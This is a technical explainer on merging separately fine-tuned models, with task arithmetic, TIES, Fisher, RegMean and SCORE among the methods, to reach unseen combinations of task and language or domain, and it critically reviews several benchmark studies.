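# Merging separately fine-tuned models to reach unseen combinations of task and language or domain

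## Unseen combinations of task and domain, and how merging is meant to reach them

Model merging combines several trained neural networks into one by doing arithmetic on their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It needs no training on pooled data, and it works mostly for networks that started from the same pretrained model. One reason to merge networks is the hope that the result can do something none of the original networks learned to do. For example, merging a network trained on English maths problems with one trained on ordinary Swahili text might produce a network that can solve maths problems in Swahili.

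Such jobs are common because labelled data is patchy. The table below shows how many training examples four datasets have in each of five languages. A dash means the dataset has no data in that language.

| Task (dataset) | English | Swahili | Telugu | Lingala | Xitsonga |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (MasakhaNEWS) | 3,309 | 1,658 | – | 608 | – |
| Tweet sentiment (AfriSenti) | – | 1,810 | – | – | 804 |
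| News summaries (XL-Sum) | yes | yes | yes | – | – |
| School maths (GSM8K, MGSM) | yes | test only | test only | – | – |

The counts in the first two rows come from *How Many Labels Does a Language Need?* (Vangala, Peddi and colleagues, 2026), a study of annotation budgets for African languages. The summaries row follows the training set that Chronopoulou, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2023) assembled for *Language and Task Arithmetic with Parameter-Efficient Layers for Zero-Shot Summarization*. The maths row uses MGSM, a set of 250 English school problems that professional translators translated into ten other languages. *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022) introduced it. Because these are test questions, Swahili and Telugu have maths data for evaluation but none for training.

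Eleven of the twenty cells have no training data. Other datasets fill some of these gaps, such as English sentiment, but the pattern is typical, and it doesn't simply divide languages with plenty of data from those with little. Lingala has data for news topics but not sentiment, and Xitsonga has the reverse. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) reports that Persian has many datasets but still lacks labels for particular tasks and domains. *Task-Lens* (2026) found similarly uneven coverage in speech data for 26 Indian languages and nine tasks. The second axis can also be something other than language, such as the source of a text (Yelp or Amazon reviews) or the style of an image (sketches or photographs).

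Nobody is going to collect data for every combination of task and language. *Parameter Space Factorization for Zero-Shot Learning across Tasks and Languages* (Ponti, Vulić and colleagues, 2020) counts 272,192 combinations, based on the 32 language-processing tasks listed on Wikipedia and an estimated 8,506 languages. *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (Marivate, 2026) reports that fewer than 80 of Africa's 2,144 languages appear in any language-processing benchmark.

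Collecting training data for one combination of task and language can take little work. Vangala and colleagues estimate that a simple news-topic classifier needs 400 to 800 labels, and that one native speaker can produce about 500 in a working day. A sentiment classifier needs thousands. Open-ended tasks cost much more. *InstructLR* (2025) puts the cost of having people correct 50,000 instruction-and-answer pairs in one West African language at $20,000, or $2,400 if an automatic filter first reduces the number to 6,000. Filtering works only where an existing language model already has some ability in the language. For translated maths problems, the *PolyMath* (2025) annotators completed about eight an hour, so a training set of 5,000 would take more than 600 hours per language, and people who can check maths in a given language are scarce. A team has to repeat this work for each new language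 and each new task.

### Base models, adapters and the two basic merges

Fine-tuning starts with a base model, a network already trained on a large amount of general data, and trains it further on a smaller, more specific dataset. The fine-tuned networks that go into a merge are called the constituent models.

Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so each new task produces another model as large as the original. With an adapter, the base model stays frozen and training changes only a small set of added weights. The most common kind is LoRA (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021). It keeps a d × k weight matrix W₀ fixed and learns a change BA, where B is d × r, A is r × k, and r is much smaller than d or k. The layer then computes W₀x + BAx. With d = k = 12,288, as in GPT-3, and r = 4, W₀ has about 151 million entries, while B and A together have about 98,000.

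Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, gave the field its basic unit, the task vector. Write θ₀ for the weights of the base model and θᵢ for those of constituent i. The task vector is the difference:

τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀

For a matrix with a LoRA adapter it is just BA, up to a fixed scaling factor. Simple averaging takes the mean of n constituents, weight by weight:

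θₘ = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₙ) / n

Task arithmetic adds up the task vectors, multiplies the sum by a scale λ, and puts the result back on the base model:

θₘ = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)

Here are both merges for a network with three weights.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| English maths model | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Swahili text model | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
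| Maths task vector | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Swahili task vector | 0 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Simple average | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 3.0 |

Fine-tuning changed the first weight only in the maths model and the second only in the Swahili model. Task arithmetic with λ = 1 keeps both changes in full, while averaging halves them. The third weight changed in opposite directions in the two models, so merging cancels the changes and loses what each contributed. This is called interference, and much of the work on more sophisticated merging methods aims to reduce it.

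Averaging n models is task arithmetic with λ = 1/n. An average of ten models therefore keeps a tenth of each model's change, which is one reason people prefer to tune λ. They normally tune it on held-out labelled examples, which is a problem when the target pair has no labels. A study that tunes λ on examples of the target pair uses data that merging was supposed to do without. Tuning on pairs the constituent models were trained on avoids this, but the best setting may not carry over to the target pair.

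Averaging the thin matrices of two LoRA adapters separately and then multiplying the results does not give the average of the two weight changes. If every matrix were a single number, with B = 2 and A = 3 in one adapter and B = 4 and A = 1 in the other, the changes would be 6 and 4, which average 5. The averaged factors are 3 and 2, and their product is 6. Two papers that both report an average of LoRA adapters may therefore be describing different calculations.

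The usual explanation for why this sort of arithmetic produces a working network is that the models share a base. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) sets out this explanation at length. Networks trained from different random starts can hold the same features in differently ordered units, so averaging them mixes unrelated features. When networks are fine-tuned from one base, their units stay lined up and their weights don't move far apart. The survey gives a bound for the midpoint of two models: its loss exceeds the mean of their two losses by at most (L/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², where L limits how sharply the loss surface curves. Averaging models that stay close together therefore adds little to that mean loss.

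If the loss is measured on Swahili maths, the bound means only that the merged model's loss can't be much higher than the average loss of the English maths model and the Swahili text model. It gives no reason to expect the merge to beat the better of the two, which is what anyone merging for a new ability wants.

### Unseen pairs, unseen tasks and held-in pairs

A held-in pair is a combination of task and language (or domain) on which at least one constituent model was trained. An unseen pair is one on which no constituent was trained, although its task and its language (or domain) each appear in the constituents' training. Ponti and colleagues formalized this distinction before merging became popular, by splitting the full grid of tasks and languages into seen and unseen combinations. Their example was finding names in Wolof, given labelled names in Vietnamese and labelled parts of speech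 in Wolof. They addressed the problem by training a single network with separate components for tasks and languages, rather than by merging models.

An unseen task is a looser notion than an unseen combination. *Fine-Grained Model Merging via Modular Expert Recombination* (2026) merges five image classifiers and tests the result on three datasets that none of the five trained on: traffic signs, handwritten digits and textures. There is no particular reason to expect that merging other classifiers would produce one that recognises textures. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) also tests unseen tasks, on which merges of large PaLM-2 models beat jointly trained models. This is evidence that merging can preserve or even improve general ability, but not that merging a model trained on English maths with one trained on Swahili text produces a model that can do maths in Swahili.

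"Unseen" means only that none of the merged models was fine-tuned on the combination. The base model was pretrained on an enormous amount of text, some of which may well have been maths in Swahili.

The distinction matters because success on held-in pairs is less useful than it looks. Tam, Kant and colleagues (2024) argue in *Realistic Evaluation of Model Merging for Compositional Generalization* that merging seldom improves held-in performance, and that anyone who wants a held-in pair can run the constituent model trained on it. Merging then saves only disk space, and very little of it when the models are adapters. By Hu and colleagues' figures, a hundred fully fine-tuned copies of GPT-3 take up about 35 terabytes, but a hundred LoRA versions take up 354 gigabytes, of which 350 are the base model, so merging the adapters would free less than 4 gigabytes.

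Merging also has practical uses that involve no unseen pair. *Improving Training Efficiency and Reducing Maintenance Costs via Language Specific Model Merging* (2026) deals with a company that has data for every language and wants to update one without retraining on all of them. Merging can bring real savings there. By contrast, a merged model that did Swahili maths well would offer something that none of its constituent models does, so people could not get it by storing all of those models instead.

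### Three designs on one small grid

For example, with two tasks, maths and summarisation, and two languages, English and Swahili, the unseen combination is maths in Swahili. Researchers have tried to reach such combinations in three ways.

In the diagonal design, each constituent model learns one task in one language, such as English maths or Swahili summaries, and the merged model is tested on the two remaining combinations, Swahili maths and English summaries. Tam and colleagues used this design in their large comparison of merging methods on images and languages. In the separate-factor design, one constituent learns the task (English maths) and the other learns only the language, usually by predicting ordinary Swahili text. In the analogy design, three of the four combinations already have models. The fourth, Swahili maths, is made by subtracting the English summaries vector from the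 Swahili summaries vector and adding the result to the English maths vector.

A rough calculation shows how much these differ. It treats a task vector as if it were a plain sum of a task part and a language part. The task parts are M for maths, S for summaries and T for predicting text, and the language parts are E for English and W for Swahili. The target is M + W. With every vector at full strength, the sums are as follows.

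| Design | Constituents | Sum of changes | Left over besides M + W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | English maths, Swahili summaries | M + E + S + W | E + S |
| Separate-factor | English maths, Swahili text | M + E + W + T | E + T |
| Analogy | English maths, Swahili summaries, minus English summaries | M + W | nothing |

Real task vectors don't split cleanly into a task part and a language part. They also contain an interaction specific to the combination, such as the number words needed for maths in Swahili, and none of the designs supplies it. Still, the simplified split suggests where each design is likely to do badly. In a diagonal merge of five tasks in five languages, the sum has ten parts, and any one target cell needs only two of them. But that single merged model is meant to serve every cell in the grid, whereas an analogy produces a model for one cell.

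In a rare side-by-side test, Chronopoulou and colleagues generated summaries in eleven languages without using summarisation data in any of them. They used an adapter trained on English summaries and adapters trained on plain text in each language. The English summary adapter alone averaged 24.2 on ROUGE-2, which measures overlap with a reference summary. Adding the target-language adapter, as in the separate-factor design, raised the average to 24.4. Also subtracting an adapter trained on English text, which makes the method close to an analogy, raised it to 25.0. The gains are small but in the direction the arithmetic predicts. The researchers similarly guessed that the subtraction weakens the model's tendency to write in English.

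The designs also need different existing data. A diagonal merge needs labels in at least one task for every language. A separate-factor merge needs only plain text, which many more languages have. An analogy needs the same second task in both languages. In the first table, an analogy can therefore reach Lingala maths through news topics, which exist in English and Lingala. It can't reach Xitsonga maths through AfriSenti, which has no English, unless plain text replaces sentiment as the second task.

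For these reasons, a result from one design is weak evidence about another. Tam and colleagues found that most merges did worse than the base model on unseen language pairs, but they tested fully fine-tuned models that each tied one task to one language. Adding a Swahili text adapter to an English maths adapter could still work. Similarly, an analogy that succeeds between two kinds of English product review has not been tested across languages.

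### Five yardsticks

A merged model's score on an unseen pair means very little alone. Five comparisons give it meaning, and few papers include all of them.

The base model is the first comparison because, without it, merging would get credit for ability the model already had. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs* (2025) reports that base models scored an average of 19.0% on MGSM before any fine-tuning, across four models and three languages. A merged model that scored 20% on that test would be only one percentage point above that average.

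A merged model should also be compared with its best single constituent. A model fine-tuned on English maths may already do better at Swahili maths because the base model knew some Swahili, in which case the gain doesn't come from merging in the Swahili ingredient. In the review experiments of Ilharco and colleagues, the largest T5 model reached 95.1% on Yelp sentiment by analogy, without any Yelp labels, but the same model fine-tuned on Amazon reviews, with no arithmetic, scored 95.0%. For the smallest T5, the figures were 89.9% and 88.6%, a larger gain. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) applies this standard to general ability, testing whether a merge can outperform every individual checkpoint. The standard slightly favours the constituents, since a user with no target labels wouldn't know which of them to pick.

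The main alternative to merging is joint training on all the constituent models' data. Without a comparison to it, readers may credit merging with a gain that came from having varied data. When Chronopoulou and colleagues averaged summarization adapters from eleven languages and tested on eleven others, the average scored 25.4, while an adapter trained on the pooled data scored 25.6. Merging was a good low-compute substitute for pooling in that test, but it did not improve on it. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) points out a limit of this comparison, which is that people often merge because they have the finished models but lack the data or computing budget to train a joint one. For them, a merge that scores slightly below joint training may still be the best option available.

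The fourth comparison is a step-by-step pipeline. For Swahili maths, the obvious one is to translate the problem into English and give it to the English maths model. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes this as common practice on MGSM. A paper that omits this comparison can show that one merging method beats others, but not whether merging beats translation. The pipeline should be harder to beat in languages with better machine translation, because its performance depends on the translator.

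The last comparison is with a model trained on the target pair itself, if labels for that pair exist. It shows how much of the possible gain the merge achieved. Ilharco and colleagues' smallest T5 scored 91.1% when trained on Yelp, so the analogy closed about half of the gap between the Amazon model and that score. Without such a figure, readers can't tell whether a one-point gain is most of what was available or a small part of it.

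This last model is only as good as its labels, though people tend to call it a ceiling. Vangala and colleagues, who used simple classifiers on letter sequences and did no merging, trained one on all 1,060 labelled Nigerian Pidgin news articles. It scored 0.888 on macro-F1, which averages accuracy over the topics. A classifier trained only on labels from the other fifteen languages scored the same, largely because English was among them.

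Expressing a result as a share of the gap can also mislead. In the same study, a sentiment classifier trained on Xitsonga tweets seemed to recover 74% of the gap between always guessing the most common label and a proper Amharic model. It had learned nothing useful about Amharic, and scored well only because it labelled most Amharic tweets negative and 67% of the test tweets were negative.

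## A shared test of eight merging methods on images and languages

Researchers who propose a merging method usually test it on their own choice of models and datasets, and mostly on held-in pairs. This makes it hard to choose a method, and harder to tell whether any of them works on unseen pairs. Tam and colleagues tested eight methods in the same three experiments. They scored every merged model on held-in and unseen pairs and compared it with the base model and a jointly trained model. The study appeared in Transactions on Machine Learning Research in 2026, but the numbers below come from its first preprint, from 2024.

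All three experiments use the diagonal design. Two use DomainNet, which contains about 586,000 images of 345 kinds of object. The objects fall into 24 categories, such as fruit, birds and tools, and the images into six domains: clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photographs and sketches. Each of the 24 constituent models learned one category in one domain, such as fruit in quick drawings or insects in sketches. That leaves 120 unseen pairs, such as fruit in sketches.

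The first experiment is image classification with CLIP, a network that matches images to text. Tam and colleagues fine-tuned only the part that processes images. The model classifies an image by finding the label whose text matches it most closely, so all 24 models share one output layer. The second experiment uses Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate images from written prompts. The models being merged are LoRA adapters, and they multiplied each adapter's two thin matrices together before merging, because merging them separately gave worse results.

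The third experiment uses mT5-xl, a text model with 3.7 billion weights that was pretrained on all five test languages. The models being merged are full fine-tunes.

| Task | Trained in | Unseen pairs tested |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | English | Arabic, Thai, German |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | Arabic | English, Thai, German |
| Summarisation | Thai | English, Arabic, German, Korean |
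| Does a word mean the same in two sentences? | German | English, Korean |
| Does a passage answer a question? | Korean | English, Arabic, Thai |

There are only 15 unseen pairs because not every task has test data in every language.

### What the methods do to the weights

The eight methods include simple averaging and task arithmetic. DARE and TIES modify task arithmetic by changing the task vectors before adding them.

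DARE sets each entry of a task vector to zero at random with probability p and multiplies the remaining entries by 1/(1 − p). With p = 0.9, about one weight change in ten remains and becomes ten times as large, so the expected value of each entry stays the same. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Language Models are Super Mario* and found that fine-tuned language models keep their abilities after losing 90% or even 99% of their weight changes. If so few changes are enough, models can be merged by adding sparse task vectors, which should change the same weight less often.

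Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) designed TIES, in *TIES-Merging*, to deal with two kinds of interference. Besides changes in opposite directions, it targets the many small changes that don't affect performance but dilute the important ones in an average. TIES has three steps:

1. Trim each task vector by keeping its largest changes, by default the top 20%, and setting the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the surviving changes across models. The sign of the total becomes the sign of the merged change.
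3. Average only the surviving changes that have this sign, multiply the result by a scale λ, and add it to the base model.

Suppose three models change one weight by +0.6, −0.2 and +0.01. TIES trims the 0.01, picks the positive sign because 0.6 is larger than 0.2, and (with λ = 1) changes the weight by 0.6. Simple averaging would change it by 0.14.

SLERP corrects a different side effect of averaging: the mean of two vectors is usually shorter than the vectors themselves. For example, two perpendicular vectors of length 1 have a mean of length 0.71. SLERP moves along the arc between them, so its midpoint keeps length 1. Because SLERP handles only two models, Tam and colleagues merged larger groups with a method from *Token Fusion* (2023), a paper about merging image features inside a network. This method stretches the average to the length of the longest vector. The correction made almost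 no difference in any of the three experiments, probably because models fine-tuned from the same base have vectors that point in nearly the same direction, which leaves little shrinkage to correct.

The remaining methods use information about what the weights do. Fisher merging, from *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging* (2021), gives each model a separate importance score Fᵢ for every weight and takes a weighted average:

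θₘ = (F₁θ₁ + F₂θ₂ + … + Fₙθₙ) / (F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₙ)

Each weight's importance score is its entry on the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. This is the squared slope of the log-probability of the model's answers with respect to that weight, averaged over examples. If a weight is 2 in one model with importance 9, and 4 in another with importance 1, the merged value is the importance-weighted average, 2.2.

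The formula comes from assuming that each model's training data gives a bell-shaped probability distribution over possible weights, centred on the trained values and narrow for weights of high importance. Fisher merging finds the set of weights with the highest joint probability under all the distributions. If every distribution were equally wide in every direction, the result would be the simple average.

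Fisher merging needs gradients from data, which someone who downloads a finished model may not have. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) replaces the Fisher with the running average of squared gradients that common optimisers already keep during training. In a merge of models for eight datasets, this worked considerably better than the properly computed Fisher, though it could do worse when the models hadn't finished training. Model owners would still need to publish the running average.

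RegMean, which *Dataless Knowledge Fusion by Merging Weights of Language Models* (2022) introduced, works on one linear layer at a time. It looks for a weight matrix whose outputs come as close as possible to each constituent's outputs on that constituent's own inputs. This is ordinary least-squares regression, with an exact solution:

Wₘ = (G₁ + … + Gₙ)⁻¹ (G₁W₁ + … + GₙWₙ)

Each entry of Gᵢ is the average product of two inputs to the layer. Merging requires these matrices but not the original training examples, which is why the title includes the word "dataless". The matrices can be large. An mT5 layer with 5,120 inputs and 2,048 outputs has about 10 million weights, but each Gᵢ for that layer has 26 million entries.

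The two formulas look alike, and Tam, Bansal and Raffel (2023) showed in *Merging by Matching Models in Task Parameter Subspaces* that averaging, Fisher merging and RegMean are all versions of one equation:

(C₁ + … + Cₙ) θₘ = C₁θ₁ + … + Cₙθₙ

For averaging, every Cᵢ is the identity matrix. For Fisher merging, it is a diagonal matrix of importance scores, and for RegMean, it is computed from the layer's inputs. The researchers' own method, MaTS, uses a fuller approximation of the Fisher that includes interactions between weights in the same layer. Solving for the merged weights exactly would require inverting a very large matrix, so MaTS uses the conjugate gradient method, which starts from a guess and improves it step by step. In the shared test, MaTS started from the task arithmetic merge, and the researchers tried 10 to 100 steps.

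The table lists what each method needs and the time Tam and colleagues measured for merging one large layer of five mT5 models. They give no time for SLERP.

| Method | Needs besides the constituents | Setting to tune | Milliseconds per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | nothing | none | 1.2 |
| SLERP | nothing | none | – |
| Task arithmetic | base model | scale | 1.9 |
| DARE | base model | scale, drop rate | 2.6 |
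| TIES | base model | scale (has a default) | 2.1 |
| Fisher merging | Fisher scores, or data to compute them | none | 0.8 |
| RegMean | input statistics, or data to compute them | shrinkage of the statistics | 49.9 |
| MaTS | Fisher statistics, or data to compute them; base model | number of steps | 4,280 |

MaTS takes thousands of times as long as averaging, partly because the code keeps moving data between processors. Computing the statistics takes extra work, although one set can be reused for many merges. Even so, a few seconds per layer is short compared with fine-tuning. A bigger obstacle is that people who publish models rarely include the statistics. Tam and colleagues suggest that this is why few people use the last three methods.

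### Small gains on unseen images

The next table shows the results of merging all the models, 24 for images and five for languages. For methods with a setting to tune, the scores are for the setting that did best on held-in pairs.

| | Classification, held-in | Classification, unseen | Generation, held-in | Generation, unseen | Languages, held-in | Languages, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
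| Base model | 60.8 | 59.4 | 31.8 | 31.6 | 25.5 | 19.8 |
| Joint training | 78.6 | 55.0 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 68.1 | 18.8 |
| Averaging | 63.2 | 60.7 | 33.0 | 32.8 | 41.4 | 16.3 |
| SLERP | 63.1 | 60.7 | 33.0 | 32.6 | 41.3 | 16.4 |
| Task arithmetic | 62.9 | 59.6 | 31.7 | 31.5 | 44.7 | 18.3 |
| DARE | 62.9 | 59.6 | 31.7 | 31.5 | 44.8 | 18.2 |
| TIES | 63.9 | 60.7 | 33.2 | 32.8 | 50.0 | 20.0 |
| Fisher merging | 63.5 | 60.5 | 32.9 | 32.7 | 26.7 | 25.4 |
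| RegMean | 66.2 | 61.5 | 32.9 | 32.8 | 50.5 | 15.6 |
| MaTS | 66.4 | 61.5 | 32.6 | 32.6 | 52.7 | 15.9 |

In image classification, every merge did at least slightly better than the base model on unseen pairs, and the best gained 2.1 percentage points. Joint training did far better than any merge on held-in pairs but lost 4.4 points on unseen ones. A model trained on fruit only as quick drawings and birds only as photographs can learn to associate the drawing style with fruit, which misleads it on a sketch of a bird. Merging seems to partly avoid this problem.

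The best merge also learned much less, closing under a third of the gap between the base model and joint training on held-in pairs. Some of its advantage on unseen pairs may therefore come from staying closer to the base model. Averaging the jointly trained model with the base model would help test this, because it would also pull the joint model back towards its starting point. Tam and colleagues didn't include that comparison, so their result shows that merging beats ordinary joint training on unseen pairs, but not that the advantage comes from combining separately trained models.

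For generation, the main measure is the CLIP score, which rates how well a picture matches its prompt. On unseen pairs, the best merges beat the base model by a little over one point and joint training by about 0.6. A one-point gain is hard to interpret alone. A second measure, FID, compares the generated pictures as a group with real ones, and lower is better. On unseen pairs, the base model scored 93.9, joint training 75.8 and averaging 69.2, while TIES reached 56.1 at its smallest scale, so the gain is not limited to the CLIP score. But several merges also beat joint training on the pairs it had trained on, which is unusual and may mean the joint model was weak.

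### Most merges fall below the base model on languages

The language results are much worse. Averaging the five models raised the held-in score from 25.5 to 41.4 but lowered the unseen score from 19.8 to 16.3. RegMean and MaTS, the strongest methods on held-in pairs, did worst on unseen ones. Joint training also fell slightly below the base model on unseen pairs, so the drop isn't specific to merging.

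Only TIES and Fisher merging scored above the base model, and the preprint contains two conflicting results for TIES. When Tam and colleagues raised its scale from 0.1 to 1.0, the unseen score fell steadily from 26.1 to 20.0 but stayed above the base model's. A separate table comparing cost with performance gives TIES an unseen score of 17.5, lower than any in the sweep. The held-in score beside it, 47.6, appears in the sweep at scales of 0.3 and 0.9, but with unseen scores of 23.7 and 20.7. For every other method, the two tables agree to within 0.6 points, so 17.5 is probably a mistake or a leftover from an earlier run.

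A third set of results, for merges of two to four language models, supports the higher figures, although its column headings appear to be in the wrong order. Under the printed headings, DARE and task arithmetic differ by four points in the two-model merges, but their scores are nearly identical elsewhere in the paper. Reordering the headings to fit the other tables would give TIES scores between 21.3 and 22.2.

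With the sweep's figures, six of the eight methods score below the base model instead of seven, because TIES now scores above it. Most merges still hurt performance on unseen language pairs.

Tam and colleagues concluded that it is safe to choose settings on held-in data, because held-in and unseen scores tend to rise and fall together. That works for TIES in image classification, where the best scale is 0.4 for held-in pairs and 0.3 for unseen ones, and using 0.4 loses only 0.2 points on unseen pairs. On languages, the best scale for held-in pairs is 1.0, which is the worst of the ten settings in the sweep for unseen pairs. A scale of 0.1 scores three points lower on held-in pairs and six points higher on unseen ones, but finding this out requires labels for the unseen pairs.

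Even the good scores need caution because three of the five tasks are multiple choice, one with three possible answers and two with two. Guessing at random on these and scoring zero on question answering and summarisation would give an average of about 23 over the 15 unseen pairs, or 27 if each task counted equally. Fisher merging scored 25.4, and TIES scored 26.1 at its best. The preprint gives only averages over tasks, so readers can't tell whether these merges improved comprehension of Thai or Korean or just produced a permitted answer more often.

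Fisher merging's held-in score supports the second explanation. At 26.7, it is barely above the base model's and about what the random guesser would get, so the merged model had lost nearly everything the individual models learned. A model that has lost the held-in tasks isn't combining them with new languages, which counts against Tam and colleagues' suggestion that Fisher merging generalises well because its rougher approximation overfits less to those tasks. A higher unseen score doesn't necessarily mean a better merge here. When RegMean broke down at the highest value of its setting, its held-in score fell from 50.5 to 19.2, but its unseen score rose from 15.6 to 18.2.

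The researchers explain the gap between images and languages by saying that crossing languages is harder. A model that can recognise drawings can be expected to cope with clip art, but training on English gives little help with writing Arabic. The diagonal design adds another difficulty, because the Thai model learned only to write summaries and the Korean model only to judge whether a passage answers a question. Their task vectors may therefore hold little knowledge of Thai or Korean that could carry over to another task.

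Each experiment also used a single base model, and mT5 is an old and fairly weak one. The ranking of methods may not hold for other base models. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* found that methods behave very similarly on larger models, and *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* found that more elaborate methods typically did not notably improve on the base model.

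### The effect of scale and of adding models

Task arithmetic is very sensitive to its scale. In image classification, a scale of 0.1 gave 62.9% on held-in pairs, 0.4 gave 13.6%, and anything above 0.6 was no better than guessing among 345 labels. This makes sense because the scale multiplies a sum of 24 task vectors, so at 0.4 the merged change is almost ten times the average change. A scale used for eight models in work that follows Ilharco and colleagues can therefore work poorly for 24.

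It also means the comparison was a little unfair to task arithmetic. Averaging 24 models corresponds to a scale of about 0.04, but the smallest scale in the sweep was 0.1. If the sweep had included averaging's scale, task arithmetic would have done at least as well as averaging on held-in pairs.

TIES worked across a wider range of scales, but at its default of 1.0 the merged image classifiers scored 57.6% on held-in pairs and 54.2% on unseen ones, both below the base model. Yadav and colleagues had developed that default on adapters and then found that it also worked well for fully fine-tuned text and image models, but it can't replace tuning when merging many more models. DARE's drop rate hardly mattered, and its classification scores stayed within 0.1 points from no dropping to 90% dropping. Dropping and rescaling leaves the expected merge unchanged, so DARE gave the same results as task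 arithmetic with some added noise.

Tam and colleagues also merged random subsets of two or more models. In image classification, averaging two models beat the base model by 10 points on the pairs they had trained on, but averaging 23 beat it by only 2.4 points. Scores on unseen pairs rose from 57.2 with two models to 59.4 with five, 60.3 with ten and 60.6 with 23. The base model scores 59.4 on unseen pairs, so averaging helped there only with more than five models.

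The researchers attribute the rise to the wider range of abilities that more models bring, despite the added interference. Part of the rise may simply reflect how the test was set up. They describe the unseen test sets as fixed, so with only two models, most of the 120 pairs involve a category or domain that neither model had learned. These pairs are not strictly unseen combinations, because at least one part was itself never learned. A low score for a two-model merge is therefore weak evidence about whether two well-chosen models can combine.

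Adding models had much less effect in the other two experiments. Averaged image generators went from 32.4 with two models to 32.9 with 24. Task arithmetic did about as well up to ten models, then fell to 31.6, which the limit on its scale also explains. With ten models, a scale of 0.1 equals averaging, and with more than ten, every scale in the sweep is larger than the one that equals averaging. Averaged language models scored 17.1, 17.9, 17.3 and 16.3 as the number rose from two to five, so the general claim that more models help on unseen pairs doesn't hold for them.

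### Newer tests on unseen image domains

Two later studies report larger gains from merging vision models, but on a different problem. In *Bridging Domains through Subspace-Aware Model Merging* (2026), Chaves, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP models on eight image datasets covering 49 domains. For each dataset, they left out one domain, merged the models trained on the others, and tested the result on the missing one. For example, the models might all learn to classify the same animals, one from photographs, one from cartoons and one from sketches, and the merged model would then be tested on paintings. This tests an unseen domain, because none of the models was trained on paintings. In a test of an unseen pair, at least one of them would have been trained on paintings of something else.

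Chaves and colleagues' method, SCORE, uses singular value decomposition, which breaks a layer's weight change into separate directions and ranks them by strength. They found that models trained on different domains of one task use much more similar directions than models trained on different tasks, and they argue that this overlap causes stronger conflicts. SCORE takes the strongest directions from every model and builds a shared set of perpendicular directions from them. It then rewrites each model's weight change as a matrix whose diagonal entries measure the change along each shared direction and whose off-diagonal entries measure how the directions mix. SCORE keeps the diagonal, discards unusually large or small off-diagonal entries, and adds up the matrices.

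| Average accuracy on the missing domain | Smaller CLIP (ViT-B/32) | Larger CLIP (ViT-L/14) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.6 | 64.5 |
| Task arithmetic | 42.5 | 53.9 |
| TIES | 64.8 | 72.5 |
| SCORE | 65.7 | 73.0 |
| Models trained on the missing domain | 78.6 | 84.3 |

With the smaller CLIP, SCORE closed about 44% of the gap between the base model and models trained on the missing domain. It beat TIES by less than one point, so merging at all matters much more than choosing between the two. Task arithmetic did poorly, scoring 5.4% on DomainNet, and scale again has a lot to do with it. Chaves and colleagues fixed the scale at 1 for every method because tuning it would have required data from the missing domain. At that setting, task arithmetic adds all the changes at full strength.

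More than three quarters of SCORE's average gain with the smaller model came from three datasets: wildlife camera photographs, skin lesions and retina scans. The base model scored below 25% on all three. On DomainNet, the gain was 2.6 points, close to the best gain Tam and colleagues found on their unseen pairs. The large gains on the first three datasets may come mostly from learning the task. Any model that has learned to diagnose skin lesions at one clinic should do better at another clinic than a general image model. The main results don't include the best single constituent or a jointly trained model, either of which would help separate the benefit of merging from the benefit of training on the task. The study also compares SCORE with an ensemble, which runs all the constituents and combines their predictions. SCORE takes a fraction of the ensemble's compute to run and still beat it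 by 1.1 to 1.9 points, which suggests that merging contributes something.

*Robust Zero-Shot Generalization for Open-Vocabulary Action Recognition via Task Arithmetic* (Morandi, Moussadek and colleagues, 2026) applies merging to recognising actions in video. It uses four datasets, merges models trained on three, and tests on the fourth. The datasets differ in both their action labels and their video sources, so they don't form a grid of tasks and domains, and the target dataset is wholly unseen.

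Merging helped more when the target was less similar to the base model's training data. The base model was trained on Kinetics-400, a large collection of everyday actions from YouTube. On the closely related Kinetics-700, merging changed accuracy by at most about a tenth of a point. On two sets of sports and film clips, the best merges gained between one and three points. On XD-Violence, a collection of violent events whose labels are the least similar to those of Kinetics-400, merging raised the larger model's accuracy from 48.9% to 59.7%. Accuracy reached 66.6% when the researchers trained eight versions of each constituent model with different settings and merged them all. A model trained on XD-Violence itself reached 84.6%.

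Merging helped most where the base model had the most to learn, which fits the results of Chaves and colleagues. But there were only four datasets, and only XD-Violence was far from what the base model knew. Morandi and colleagues also chose the scale of each merge by measuring accuracy on labelled validation videos from the target dataset. They present merging as a way to avoid collecting sensitive surveillance footage, but a team with no such footage would have to set the scale some other way.

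## Predicting a missing model from three related ones

The analogy design estimates the fourth model in a two-by-two grid from the other three. For example, it predicts a Swahili maths model by assuming that switching from summaries to maths changes the weights in the same way in Swahili as in English.

Write τ₁₂ for the task vector of domain 1 and task 2, and label the other three in the same way. The rule is:

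τ₂₂ ≈ τ₁₂ − τ₁₁ + τ₂₁

The two vectors with a plus sign are the positive vectors. In the example, they belong to English maths, which shares the target model's task, and Swahili summaries, which shares its language. The result is usually scaled, as in task arithmetic. The rule works on adapters as well as full fine-tunes, and AdaMergeX uses it to combine language and task adapters.

### When the estimate is exact

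Any grid of task vectors splits into four kinds of part:

τᵢⱼ = m + aᵢ + bⱼ + cᵢⱼ

Here m is common to all four models, aᵢ depends only on the domain, and bⱼ depends only on the task. The interaction cᵢⱼ is whatever is left over for that particular combination. Putting this into the rule gives:

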